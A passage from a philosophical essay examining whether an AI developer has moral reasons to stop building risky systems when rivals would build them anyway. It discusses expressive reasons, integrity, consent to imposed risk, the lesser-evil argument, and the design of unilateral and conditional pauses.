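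According to Adams, a symbolic act can also lose its value if it does too much harm to what it is supposed to stand for. If A's stopping raised expected deaths by letting a less careful firm take the lead, it would be strange to stop out of concern for people's lives. Anyone who knew the likely effect would have trouble seeing any concern for life in A's decision, so the expressive reason would be undermined as well as outweighed.

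Robert Nozick proposed a way of combining symbols and consequences in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). He scored an act by adding three quantities, each multiplied by a weight:

value of an act = (*w*₁ × causal expected utility) + (*w*₂ × evidential expected utility) + (*w*₃ × symbolic utility)

The causal term covers the act's likely effects, the evidential term covers what the act is a sign of, and the symbolic term covers the value to the agent of what the act stands for. Even if A's stopping would neither change the risk of catastrophe nor indicate any change in it, stopping can still score higher on the symbolic term than building does.

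Nozick was describing rational choice in general, so his formula doesn't show that the symbolic term has any moral weight. He also saw that symbols can mislead. People may go on supporting drug laws that don't reduce drug use because the laws symbolise an effort to reduce it. A developer could make the same mistake by sticking with a symbolic gesture when a less dramatic measure would do more good.

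Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, argues that when people separate themselves from an unjust practice of their own social group, this matters for judging them as individuals but is far less important for changing society. If A's managers could use their influence to get a good law passed, they shouldn't neglect that chance for the sake of leaving the race in a memorable way.

These are all reasons to put saving lives before symbolic gestures, but if premise (1) is true, no lives depend on A's choice. When a harm is over-determined in this way, the expressive reason is weighed only against things like A's profits, its employees' jobs and its investors' hopes. The expressive reason is therefore least likely to be outweighed in the situation that the no-difference argument describes.

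Bennett leaves open how strong expressive reasons are, and no formula is likely to settle it. In the tank factory case, their strength seems to depend on how much the worker would lose by acting on them and how serious the wrong is. Few people would blame him for staying if his children would go hungry without his wages, but his excuse is much weaker if he could easily find other work and stays because the tanks pay better. A's directors and most of its engineers could find other work.

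The weight of the expressive reason also depends on whether A could express its opposition while giving up less. If a speech were enough, the expressive reason would favour making one and continuing to build. But a developer that continues to build undermines its own speech, so the expressive reason favours stopping. That reason is slight compared with a real chance of saving lives, but it may well be decisive when the only reason to continue is profit, because a company that cites its profits as grounds for putting everyone at a 10% risk expresses the indifference its critics complain of.

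## Integrity, imposed risk and the lesser evil

An expressive reason to stop depends on a prior judgement that the race is bad, but A may also have reasons that depend less on that judgement. If A builds, A itself does the dangerous thing and exposes eight billion people to a 10% risk without asking them. These reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they concern what A itself does, so B's readiness to do the same four months later does not obviously remove them. A careful developer may accept all this and still argue that building is the lesser evil.

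### George and the keener chemist

George, the chemist whose case came up earlier, has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older colleague can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes chemical warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will continue its research without him. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

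In *A critique of utilitarianism*, Williams (1973) used George's story to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one that produces the most well-being. A utilitarian would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this answer leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what he does, an idea he connected with integrity.

Williams did not conclude that people should always refuse to take part in something terrible. In his companion case, Jim arrives in a South American town where an army captain, Pedro, is about to have twenty innocent prisoners shot. Pedro offers to release nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one. As Venkatesh (2024) points out in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, Williams thought that the utilitarian was "probably right" about Jim, and he denied that he was trying to refute utilitarianism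 by counter-example. He objected that the theory ignores who does the killing. If Jim refuses, Pedro kills twenty people, and a utilitarian would judge Jim's refusal to be as bad as if he had shot all twenty himself.

On Venkatesh's reading, integrity is the unity between a person, his projects and his actions. Any weapon that George helped to develop would come from a project he had made his own, unlike the other chemist's weapons, even though George could have kept that chemist out of the laboratory. Venkatesh also thinks that Williams was making a psychological point: someone who treats his deepest projects as dispensable whenever something else would produce more good isn't really committed to them. That seems true of a developer that pledges to stop if it can't make a system safe, but treats the pledge as open to revision whenever a rival looks likely to go ahead. Such a developer might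 still be right to drop its pledge, since Williams thought Jim should set aside his own commitment not to kill.

George has a better excuse for taking the job than A has for building. His refusal would make the research more dangerous and leave his family poor, whereas in the invented case B's system is no worse than A's. If George has a reason to refuse, A seems to have one too, with weaker reasons against refusing.

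However, the comparison fails if integrity means only loyalty to one's own convictions. George has always opposed chemical warfare, but a company founded to build powerful AI betrays no conviction by building it. A developer would then have more reason to leave the race the more scrupulous it was, and the most reckless would have none. Special responsibility is a better basis for A's reason to leave, because A's system would come from A's project whatever A's directors believed about the danger.

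This reason can also remain when other reasons outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes a ship's officer who beats drowning people away from an overcrowded lifeboat with an oar. He saves as many lives as anyone could have, but his anguish afterwards is not irrational. Williams called this agent-regret, which is regret that one did something oneself, not just that it happened. If the officer's regret is justified, then he had a reason not to beat those people away, even though he was right to do it. Likewise, an argument that A should build on balance wouldn't show that A had no reason to stop.

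### When not to build

Researchers at Stanford University made an early attempt to apply Williams to AI in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt for many purposes. In a short section called "When not to build", the researchers consider the argument that if we don't build a model, someone else will, and will probably do it worse. They answer that comparing only the harm from the two models misses the importance of integrity, because it matters very much who builds the bad one. They cite Williams for this, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard for the claim that people have reasons not to build what they cannot endorse as right to build.

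The passage states the view but doesn't defend it at length, so it won't persuade anyone who already accepts premise (2). The researchers also reason quite differently about whether to release an existing model. They argue that the harm a well-resourced group could do with it, such as a large disinformation campaign, should not weigh heavily against release, because that group could probably build a similar model anyway. This argument from replacement is compatible with what they say about integrity only if a developer is responsible for building a bad model in a way that it isn't responsible for what others do with a good one. Williams could perhaps accept that, since the disinformation would come from somebody else's project, but Gardner presumably would not, since he wanted the arms dealer to justify his own deals.

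The Stanford researchers also argue that if even one company builds the most effective version of an ethically dubious model, its competitors lose ground by not doing the same. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version of his essay, Williams sets such effects aside for George, whose situation isn't public enough to set a precedent, but a leading developer's situation is. The researchers conclude that when not to build is a collective question as well as an individual one. In 2021 they thought AI research lacked what helps medicine settle such questions, including widely accepted oaths, regulators and official ethics reviews.

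### A risk nobody agreed to

The people whom A puts at risk may not care about A's integrity, but they have their own complaint. Häggström asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with our two closest relatives as a bridge ahead begins to rise for a ship. The driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap to save five minutes. Any sane passenger would say no, because the jump carries a 1% risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

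Häggström compares the driver with Altman, who had not yet released GPT-5 when the paper appeared in August 2025. In Altman's case, nobody knows the probability of catastrophe, the stakes are vastly greater, and the people at risk are not asked, whereas the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences strengthen Altman's obligation to hold back. This is less clear for the stakes, because the possible benefits are greater too. A useful AI system could do far more good than saving a family five minutes. But if the possible harm is everyone's death, it's hard to see how the benefits could increase as much as the harm does.

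No developer can reduce the risk to zero, and nobody should demand that. Häggström remarks that even crossing a street has a minute chance of setting off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo did in 1914. There must be a maximum probability of extinction that we should accept for the sake of AI, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called a person's *Faust parameter*. He put his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save us from the many other dangers humanity faces. Häggström doesn't name a figure, but he thinks the present risk is far above any acceptable one, and that developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a system. He also reports that in 2023 Amodei estimated the risk at between 10 and 25%, which is at least five times Aaronson's limit.

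A Faust parameter is easy to misuse because each developer can apply it separately to each release. If every release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 of them. To keep the total risk over 35 releases down to 2%, each could carry only about 0.06%. Someone would also have to decide how to divide that 2% among the companies, and at present each company decides for itself. Aaronson's willingness to accept 2% also doesn't bind anyone else, and a developer whose releases put everyone at risk can't simply adopt the limit of the most risk-tolerant person.

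Häggström doubts that asking each person for consent, as doctors ask their patients, can work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, hardly any large engineering project could go ahead, and humanity would have to forgo the kind of progress that has made it so much richer. If nobody had a veto, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it, and the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson denies that this counts as informed consent. Häggström instead wants collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He says no such elections have taken place, and he thinks it is unjust for the companies to proceed without them.

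The complaint about consent still applies when B is ready to take over. Suppose a second driver will force the family into his own taxi and jump the bridge if the first driver won't. If both drive equally well, the family is in equal danger either way. But the first driver would still wrong them by jumping without their permission, even though they would have gone over the bridge anyway, and he wouldn't wrong them by staying where he is.

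Now suppose the second driver is drunk. The family might beg the first driver to make the jump, just as the prisoners in Williams's story beg Jim to accept Pedro's offer. A developer that sees its rivals as drunk drivers could claim that people would consent if they understood the alternatives.

### The lesser-evil argument

That developer would be relying on the lesser-evil argument, which has four premises.

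1. If we don't build the system, somebody else soon will.
2. Our system would be less dangerous than theirs.
3. If we finish first, the world will face our risk instead of theirs.
4. We may impose a risk on people to spare them a greater one.

The argument's conclusion is that we may build the system. This argument fails in the original version of the invented case because B's system is exactly as dangerous as A's. It could succeed only in the variant where B's system carries a 20% risk.

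Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years studying the risks of AI at Open Philanthropy, thinks only an argument of this general kind could justify racing. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he wrote that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, don't currently justify the danger of building it, and that the only viable justifications appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. He thinks the danger is too great even for someone entirely selfish, because waiting at least a few years for safety research would probably serve people alive today better than going ahead now.

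Carlsmith's claim sets only a minimum for a justification, and he mentions a bad justification that meets it: other people will build superintelligence anyway "and I want to be part of the action". If he is right, a company that cites cures and economic growth has not yet justified joining the race. It has to defend its forecast that others will build superintelligence anyway and its claim to be safer than they are.

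### Replacing a risk or adding to it

The third premise is not obviously true. Suppose A finishes first with a 10% risk of catastrophe and, if no catastrophe follows, B finishes four months later with an independent 20% risk. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 28%, compared with 20% if A had never built anything. A has made things worse by finishing first, even though its system was safer than B's.

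To break even, A's system would therefore have to cut B's risk from 20% to about 11%, perhaps by finding flaws in B's system or defending people against it. A could also use its system to stop B from finishing at all, but it would then be exercising another kind of power that nobody had agreed to give it. People who say that a safe developer should finish first don't always explain what it would do after that.

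A company can do some good without finishing first. Carlsmith lists things a leading developer is unusually well placed to do, such as studying the most capable models, publishing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would seriously damage its business. Using up a lead on safety work is a good example, because A's customers and investors are paying for that lead.

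A also can't be sure of winning. Suppose, for illustration, that A's system carries a 10% risk and B's carries 20%, that only the first system finished matters, and that A has a 60% chance of finishing first. If A races, the overall risk is 60% of 10% plus 40% of 20%, or 14%. If B would slow down and take more care once A left, reducing its risk to 12%, A would do better to leave. A would need at least an 80% chance of winning for racing to be no worse than leaving, even though its system is half as risky as the one B would build in a race.

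### Every company can think it is the safer one

The industry's history gives some reason to doubt the second premise. DeepMind's founders set out to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. According to Häggström, who draws on an account by Connor Leahy and colleagues, OpenAI grew out of similar ideals and a distrust of DeepMind. Distrust of OpenAI then led to Anthropic, and later to xAI. Each new company added a competitor to the race its founders were worried about.

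If four companies each believe that they are the safest, at least three are wrong. One may be right and have good evidence, such as better test results or a record of delaying releases even when that hurt its business. But a sincere belief in one's own carefulness is poor evidence, because people at the other three companies have it too. A developer should ask whether an informed outsider with no shares in any of the companies would judge its system to be less dangerous, and by how much.

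Companies may also differ less than their reputations suggest. Carlsmith thinks that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thinks even the best available plan amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem for us, and that every company is on course to make that bet or a worse one. If most of the danger comes from problems nobody yet understands, A could be much more conscientious than B but only slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe.

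Carlsmith nevertheless believes that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. When he imagines the industry without it, he feels worse about the future. He adds that this comparison could change depending on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. If they would otherwise be advising governments or testing other companies' models, the world without Anthropic might be safer than it first appears.

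### A forecast that helps to make itself true

The first premise makes the other developers sound like a natural force. Häggström quotes Altman's 2019 remark that "technology happens because it is possible". The Stanford researchers had a good reply to this way of talking, which was that technology isn't an external force like gravity, because people choose what to build.

Those people include the ones who make the forecast. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls the argument from competition "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company disregarded it, each would have less reason to race. The paper doesn't regard this as decisive. It grants that the ethics of technological races is difficult, and a company that disregards the argument alone can't make the others do the same. But it maintains that the leading company has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race. This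 applies directly to A, since the leader has the most influence on how fast the others feel they must go.

The forecast can be true even though A helped to make it true. Suppose a farmer spreads a rumour that the village well is running dry, and everyone rushes to fill their barrels. By evening the well really is low, and he can truthfully say that his family will go thirsty unless he fills his barrel too. He may be right to fill it, but he also owes it to the village to try to end the panic, and it would be shameless of him to keep spreading the rumour. A developer that told investors and governments that a race was inevitable is in a similar position.

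### Harming some people to prevent worse

The fourth premise may be false even if the first three are true. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* recommends scepticism towards anyone who proposes to harm some individuals for a greater good. People have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of their own group's interests, and ordinary morality sets an extremely high bar for harming some for a possible benefit to others. In the paper's example, a company called OpenMind emulates a human brain in software. It deceives, confines and brainwashes the resulting mind, Emma, and defends this by saying that less ethical competitors would otherwise capture the market.

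The objection is weaker when applied to A. Emma suffers so that others may benefit, whereas the people A endangers are the same people B would endanger. If A's system would replace a 20% risk of everyone's death with a 10% risk, each of these people would have a better chance of surviving. Jim's case is similar, because the prisoner he shoots would have died anyway.

The bar should still be high, because A is choosing for people who haven't agreed to its choice and can't check its figures. Jim could see the prisoners and the guns, and he had no time to do anything else. A's directors rely on a forecast about B and a comparison with B that flatters A, and they have other things they could try first. If a drunk driver is waiting to take the family, the first driver should at least try to get the drunk driver's keys. Carlsmith says the clear solution in principle is to ensure that nobody develops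 superintelligence until we know far more about how to do it safely. He also thinks private companies should never have the power to expose everyone alive to such a danger.

### Clean hands at other people's expense

A refusal can also be wrong. If only the first system matters and B's would carry a 20% risk, A would raise expected deaths by 800 million by leaving the race. Solzhenitsyn's resolve that the lie should not come through him is admirable when it harms nobody else, but here A would be exposing other people to a greater risk of death so that the catastrophe would not be A's doing.

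Williams acknowledged that utilitarians would accuse Jim of self-indulgent squeamishness if he let twenty people die because he couldn't bear to shoot one. He replied that they would not be adding an argument, only inviting us to look at Jim's feelings from a utilitarian point of view. That reply is fair if the objection is to Jim's feelings, but the nineteen people he could have saved have an objection that doesn't depend on utilitarianism.

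According to Venkatesh, the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford answers Williams by arguing that, under any plausible morality, people should set aside their deepest commitments in an emergency. Venkatesh is sympathetic, and adds that someone who wouldn't give up a project even to stop Satan from tormenting all of humanity would be dangerously fanatical. Carlsmith makes the milder criticism that some people who work on AI safety have been "overly purist" in worrying that safety research might speed up the development of more capable systems.

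If all the factual premises of the lesser-evil argument were true and the difference in risk were large, A's reason to stay out would probably be outweighed. Carlsmith doesn't think that Anthropic should shut down on its own under current conditions, though he allows that a time may come when it should. But a company that relies on the argument also accepts limits on what it may do. For example, Jim may shoot only one prisoner, and he may not shoot anyone if Pedro decides to let them all go.

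In the same way, A may take only as much risk as it needs to keep a more dangerous system from coming first. If it is four months ahead, it should spend those months on testing rather than on extending its lead. If B becomes as careful as A, A can no longer claim that its own system is the lesser evil. A should also support measures that would stop every developer, including itself, which Carlsmith expects of Anthropic too. If A lobbied against a law that would have stopped both developers, it could no longer say that B had left it no choice.

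## Stopping alone and stopping on condition that others stop

A developer that relies on the lesser-evil argument treats its rivals' conduct as something it can't change, and its rivals treat its conduct the same way. One can instead ask what policy all the developers should follow, and hold each of them to it. This approach gives A a different kind of reason to stop, but it doesn't settle what A should do if B or C won't follow the policy.

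### What if everyone did that?

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues against racing in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Building on the Golden Rule and Kant's categorical imperative, he holds that we should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. People often criticise queue-jumpers with a similar argument, asking what would happen if everyone jumped the queue.

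If A, B and C all stopped, there would be no catastrophe, so by this test A shouldn't build even if premise (1) is true. The test is about what would happen if everyone followed a policy, not what B will do.

A might reply that it follows a narrower policy of building only if a less careful company would otherwise finish first. If everyone followed that policy and judged the others correctly, nobody would build. The least careful company would not build, because no other company is less careful. The second least careful would then have nobody to forestall, and so on up to the most careful. But companies don't judge one another correctly. Vitalik suggests that in an ordinary conflict, both sides may have equally good grounds for thinking they are right. In practice, a company can only follow the policy of building if it *believes* the others are less careful, and if A, B and C all believe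 that, all three build.

Vitalik borrows a distinction from the blogger Scott Alexander, whose recent views he is attacking. Alexander once called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for everyone. By that standard, racing looks like a symmetric weapon, because computing power and a head start help a reckless company as much as a careful one.

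The universalising test is harder to defend when some companies won't follow the policy. If nobody stole, we could all leave our doors unlocked, but that is no reason to leave a door unlocked in a town with burglars. Similarly, even if it would be good for everyone to stop, it doesn't follow that A should stop alone when B is going to build a more dangerous system than A's. This objection is much weaker in the original version of the invented case, where A's stopping exposes nobody to a greater risk.

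### Leaving restraint to the others

Suppose a village agrees not to water its gardens during a drought, and one man waters his at night. His watering doesn't measurably lower the river, but his neighbours can still complain that he benefits from their restraint without showing any himself. This complaint is about fairness and doesn't depend on whether his watering affects the river, so it counts against premise (3).

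Fairness gives a developer a reason to join a stop that others have begun, but no obvious reason to begin one, because others can complain that it is exploiting their restraint only if they are already holding back. If B delays a release for two months of testing and publishes the results, and A uses both the results and the two months to extend its lead, B can complain that A is exploiting B's caution. In the invented case, however, B and C are racing, so B can't reproach A for not holding back when B isn't holding back either.

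Some people in the industry say they would join a general pause. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He replied "I think so" (transcript in Shapira, *Special Report*). If A, B and C all take this position and do nothing more, they will go on racing, each waiting for the others. A could most easily go first, because it can pause for three months and still finish before B, whereas any pause by B leaves it further behind. If the three companies owe the public a joint stop, it seems unfair of A to leave the first move to a company that would lose more by making it.

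### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

In one thought experiment, twins think so similarly that they always give the same answer to any question. They sit in separate rooms, and each writes down "stop" or "race". Neither can influence the other, but each knows that her sister will write the same word she does. If both would rather stop together than race together, it seems foolish for either to write "race", even if racing would be better for her whatever her sister had written. Some decision theorists conclude that we should choose as if we were deciding for everyone who reasons as we do.

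If A and B are like the twins, A should stop, because B will then stop too. Carlsmith doesn't think this argument shows that Anthropic should shut down on its own. Some companies in the race, and some that might join it, have beliefs and intentions that suggest they would keep going whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't linked to Anthropic's, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as deciding theirs.

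The objection is sound but limited, because one such company doesn't make the similarity between the others irrelevant. Suppose A and B reason alike but C reasons differently. C would finish a year after A, with a 20% risk. Suppose only the first system finished matters, and A could reduce its own risk from 10% to 5% by spending most of that year on safety.

| What A and B both do | Who finishes first | Risk of catastrophe |
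|---|---|---|
| Race | A | 10% |
| Stop for good | C | 20% |
| Pause for eleven months, then carry on | A, a month before C | 5% |

A should then choose the eleven-month pause. It couldn't pause that long alone, because B would finish after four months. Because A and B are alike, both have a reason to hold back, but C's progress limits how long they can. If C's system carried a 10% risk instead of 20%, stopping for good would be no worse than racing, but the eleven-month pause would still be better than either. The pause could be longer if C depends on copying the leaders. ChinaTalk argues, for example, that if American developers held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from.

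Carlsmith mentions theories that go further, on which A should follow the policy that C would adopt if it had better values or thought more clearly. He finds this less natural, and it is hard to see how it helps, since C will act on the decisions it actually makes. He also mentions choosing the policy one would have picked while knowing less about one's own position. Someone who didn't yet know whether she would be running A, B or C might well want all three to stop, but once she knows she is running C, she may not care what she would have wanted earlier.

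A's directors would also find it hard to tell whether B reasons as they do. Two companies can publish nearly identical warnings and still decide differently when money runs low. But A and B can talk to each other. If they are alike enough for the argument to work, they should have little trouble agreeing to stop together, and an agreement could also bind companies that reason differently.

### The quarrel over SURA

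In the autumn of 2026, people who fear a catastrophe from AI disagreed publicly about whether a developer must stop alone. Alexander had earlier defended a pause that would bind everyone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue on his blog Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a mutual, enforceable pause argues with an opponent who can only attack unilateral ones. The exasperated supporter says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause and offers to criticise anyone who does. In "Against SURA", Alexander in effect made that criticism himself.

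SURA, which stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", is, as Alexander defines it, a duty that holds whatever the effects. His definition, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his reply, covers companies, employees and countries that are "alignment-pilled", meaning that they take seriously the danger of AI systems whose goals differ from ours. Such companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Their employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their employer is better than its competitors. Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others to continue.

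Alexander argues against it mainly on the basis of its effects. He divides the possible strategies into Plan A, a global pause, and Plan C, which covers everything else. (These letters are unrelated to developers A and C.) In Vitalik's summary of Plan C, the companies that worry about alignment first widen their lead. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they pause together, work on safety, and release their system at the last moment before the others catch up. This is close to what developers A and B would choose in the table above. Zvi reports that Alexander considers Plan A the best strategy but unlikely to happen, and thinks SURA would wreck Plan C for a better chance at Plan A.

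How much that matters depends on how well Plan C would work. Alexander put the overall probability of doom at 25%, and thought that a really good version of Plan C had a more than 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, one of his critics, found it "extremely wild" to expect that a lead of six to twelve months would be enough to solve the alignment problem.

A made-up example shows why they disagree about SURA too. Suppose a global pause would guarantee survival, and SURA would raise the chance of a pause from 10% to 15%. Someone who thinks we have a 75% chance of surviving under Plan C should reject SURA if it would lower that chance by more than about 1.5 percentage points. Someone who thinks the chance of surviving under Plan C is only 10% could accept a fall of up to about five points.

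In reply, Zvi argues from both duty and effects. He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" not to stop. He says racing to superintelligence looks rather evil to a deontologist, someone who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever their results, though he isn't one himself. He completely rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway. He also thinks people who quit and sound the alarm do make a pause more likely, and that reasonable forms of SURA probably help even Plan C, though extreme forms might not.

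Zvi also allows that a cost-benefit analysis could justify racing, as long as nobody pretends the act is innocent. This seems to allow the excuse he has just rejected, since what others would do will affect the costs and benefits. His position is consistent if he means that a rival's readiness to race can help outweigh the reason to stop but never removes it. In that case he rejects the no-difference argument but not necessarily the lesser-evil argument.

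Vitalik bases his objection on a duty to follow policies that everyone could follow, although those policies are identified by their effects. He says Plan C is very different in tone from the view that America should simply get to powerful AI first and dominate, but that both assume we are the good side and must therefore accelerate. Alexander replied that he had always wanted a mutual pause first and a pause among the more safety-minded companies second. But he denied that, if bargaining failed, people should press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He compared this to asking good people to desert the Ukrainian army, or asking one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

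Neither comparison fits the invented case well. Many people think a country may defend itself even if fewer people would die if it surrendered, but A has no comparable right to endanger eight billion bystanders. One country's nuclear weapons may deter another from using its own, whereas A's finishing first doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe if A's system is as likely to cause one as a rival's.

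*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace 2026) offers different comparisons. In one, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, defeat the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government disrupts the cartels, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? Most of us would say it should arrest them. But in that scenario somebody has already dealt with the cartels, and Alexander was asking what to do when nobody has. Pace's example supports the view that the citizens are doing something seriously wrong, which he thinks Alexander's comparisons obscure. It doesn't settle whether the citizens should disarm while the cartels are still trying to overthrow the government.

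### A pause that can end

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest kind of unilateral pause. Irving prefers one in which a leading company announces that it has stopped capabilities research, and resumes if nobody follows. The company would move its researchers to alignment and products rather than dismiss them. Irving defends this pause by its effects. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* also argues from effects, and disputes Anthropic's claim that less cautious rivals prevent it from pausing alone.

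Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes something similar for the United States. The country would pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. This argument, too, rests on the effects of pausing. The proposal also shows that a country can stop first without promising to stop for good.

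Irving calls his pause unilateral because the company starts it alone. But the company continues it only if others stop too, so the pause is also conditional. A company could instead wait to stop until others have agreed to do the same. Astral Codex Ten reports that David Krueger, who spoke at protests in favour of a pause, recommends that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, then the United States and China, and finally the rest of the world.

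Irving argues that a promise to stop if others stop isn't necessarily easier to obtain than a decision to stop now, even though it commits the company to less. A company that makes the conditional promise has to act later on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies tend not to do. Suppose company A has promised to stop once company B does, and B announces that it has "substantially reduced" its largest training runs. A's safety team thinks this meets the condition, but its sales team disagrees, and A continues training while they argue.

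Irving's own pause has the same problem, because A would still have to judge whether B had followed before deciding to resume. But A would stay stopped while it made up its mind, whereas it would keep racing if it were still waiting to begin a pause.

### What a conditional stop needs

If A promises to stop when B does and B promises to stop when A does, both can keep racing forever without breaking their promises. They can avoid this by agreeing to stop once enough parties have signed. A comment on *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* suggests a pledge modelled on Kickstarter, the website that charges a project's backers only if enough people contribute. Companies and countries would commit to shutting down their AI programmes if a critical mass of others did the same. If A, B and C agreed to stop on 1 March once all three had signed, none would have to stop before the others. But C could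 then prevent the stop by refusing to sign, so A and B might settle for two signatures as long as C remained far behind.

They would also have to define stopping. *AI breakout time* describes several possibilities, including a freeze at the present frontier, a ban on exceeding some dangerous level of capability, and a cap on the number of chips each company may hold. Each option favours some companies over others. If every company froze at its current level, A would keep its lead, and B and C would have reason to object. If B and C could catch up before stopping, A would lose the lead it might want in case the agreement collapsed.

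Irving thinks it is much easier for a company to define a pause in terms of its own teams and projects first and align the definition with other companies' later. But another company may not accept that definition as a real stop. When Anthropic postponed a large training run late in 2026, its smaller-scale research continued and made up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

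A definition of stopping needn't cover the systems people already use. Rodriguez points out that if developers stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, customers could still use today's chatbots. A could then keep earning money while it waited for B. A commenter on *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* takes a similar view but warns that work on narrow applications might produce parts of a more general system. A and B would have to decide which product research to allow, and each would be tempted to count its own as harmless.

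Even a precise definition is little use if A can't tell whether B is keeping to it. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. They wrote, as quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world lacks such tools and that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Alexander's dialogue proposes that America and China monitor each other's data centres, and the character who supports the idea claims that this would be less intrusive than nuclear monitoring has been. Companies might accept an independent inspector more readily than engineers from a rival.

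An inspector who watches only the data centres could miss what staff are doing. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* explains that staff can defeat a pause by quietly breaking it inside the company or by leaving to speed up a competitor's work. The post recommends keeping capabilities researchers happy during a pause, which fits Irving's plan to give them other work. A company that hasn't prepared for this has a strong incentive never to pause.

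A deadline matters most if A stops first. Without one, B can keep racing while saying that it is still considering whether to follow. If A is four months ahead, it can give B three months to decide and still be in the lead. But if B wants to win, it can keep working during those months and end up only one month behind. A would then have given up most of its lead to find out what B wanted. That might be worthwhile if A had a real chance of ending the race, but not if B had already made its intentions clear.

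Finally, the developers need a rule for starting again. They might resume because the others haven't stopped, or because the work has become safe enough. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, bases resumption on safety. Under its scheme, a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses the relevant work, and the other developers learn of the failure and pause theirs. They all resume only when they have taken adequate precautions and reached certain safety thresholds. In its simplest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Alexander's dialogue similarly combines a "red line" that would start a pause with "green lines" that would end it.

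Thresholds of this kind require good measurements. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, distinguishes the ability to restrain development from the ability to make new systems safe and the ability to estimate how dangerous they are. Stopping only restrains development. If A and B stop for a year and learn nothing about safety or how to measure it, they will have no better reason to restart than they had to continue.

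People also disagree about whether an industry that stopped could start again. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on the momentum of investment, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long period of little funding or interest. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Frightened investors could make a restart slower and more expensive than the developers had planned. But if AI promises anything like the benefits its supporters expect, it is hard to see why investors would stay away permanently.

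If A restarts because B refused to follow, A must still justify its decision to build. If A stopped in order to end the race, that reason may no longer apply, since B has shown that it won't stop. But if A stopped because it had no right to expose people to a 10% risk without their consent, B's refusal doesn't give A that right.

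## Whether a company can have moral reasons to abstain

A person can have or lack a right to put others at risk, but A is a company. It has no brain or feelings, and it acts only through people. If only people can have moral reasons, then A has no moral reason to stop, and the conclusion of the no-difference argument is true of A whatever B does. A's defenders shouldn't welcome this, because A would then have no moral reason to do anything else, including keep its promises or cure diseases.

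### How a company acts

Peter French's *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) is the best-known argument that companies can be responsible for what they do. French used Donald Davidson's theory of action, under which you are the agent of an event if you did it intentionally under some description. For example, if you switch on a light on purpose and unwittingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did. French therefore had to show that a company can act intentionally.

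French appealed to what he called a corporation's internal decision structure. It has a chart of who may decide what, and rules, mostly drawn from the company's policies, for recognising which decisions are the company's. In his example, Gulf Oil's executives vote to join a uranium cartel. If they follow the proper procedure and joining fits the company's policy, Gulf Oil has joined for reasons of its own. One executive may have voted in favour to get a promotion, but that was his reason and not Gulf Oil's.

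By this standard, A has decided to start a dangerous training run if its board approves the run, but not if an engineer starts it secretly. In the second case, A may still be to blame for lax security. The official organization chart can be misleading, however. If A's founder settles everything privately and the board then approves it, the board's vote is little evidence of how A makes decisions.

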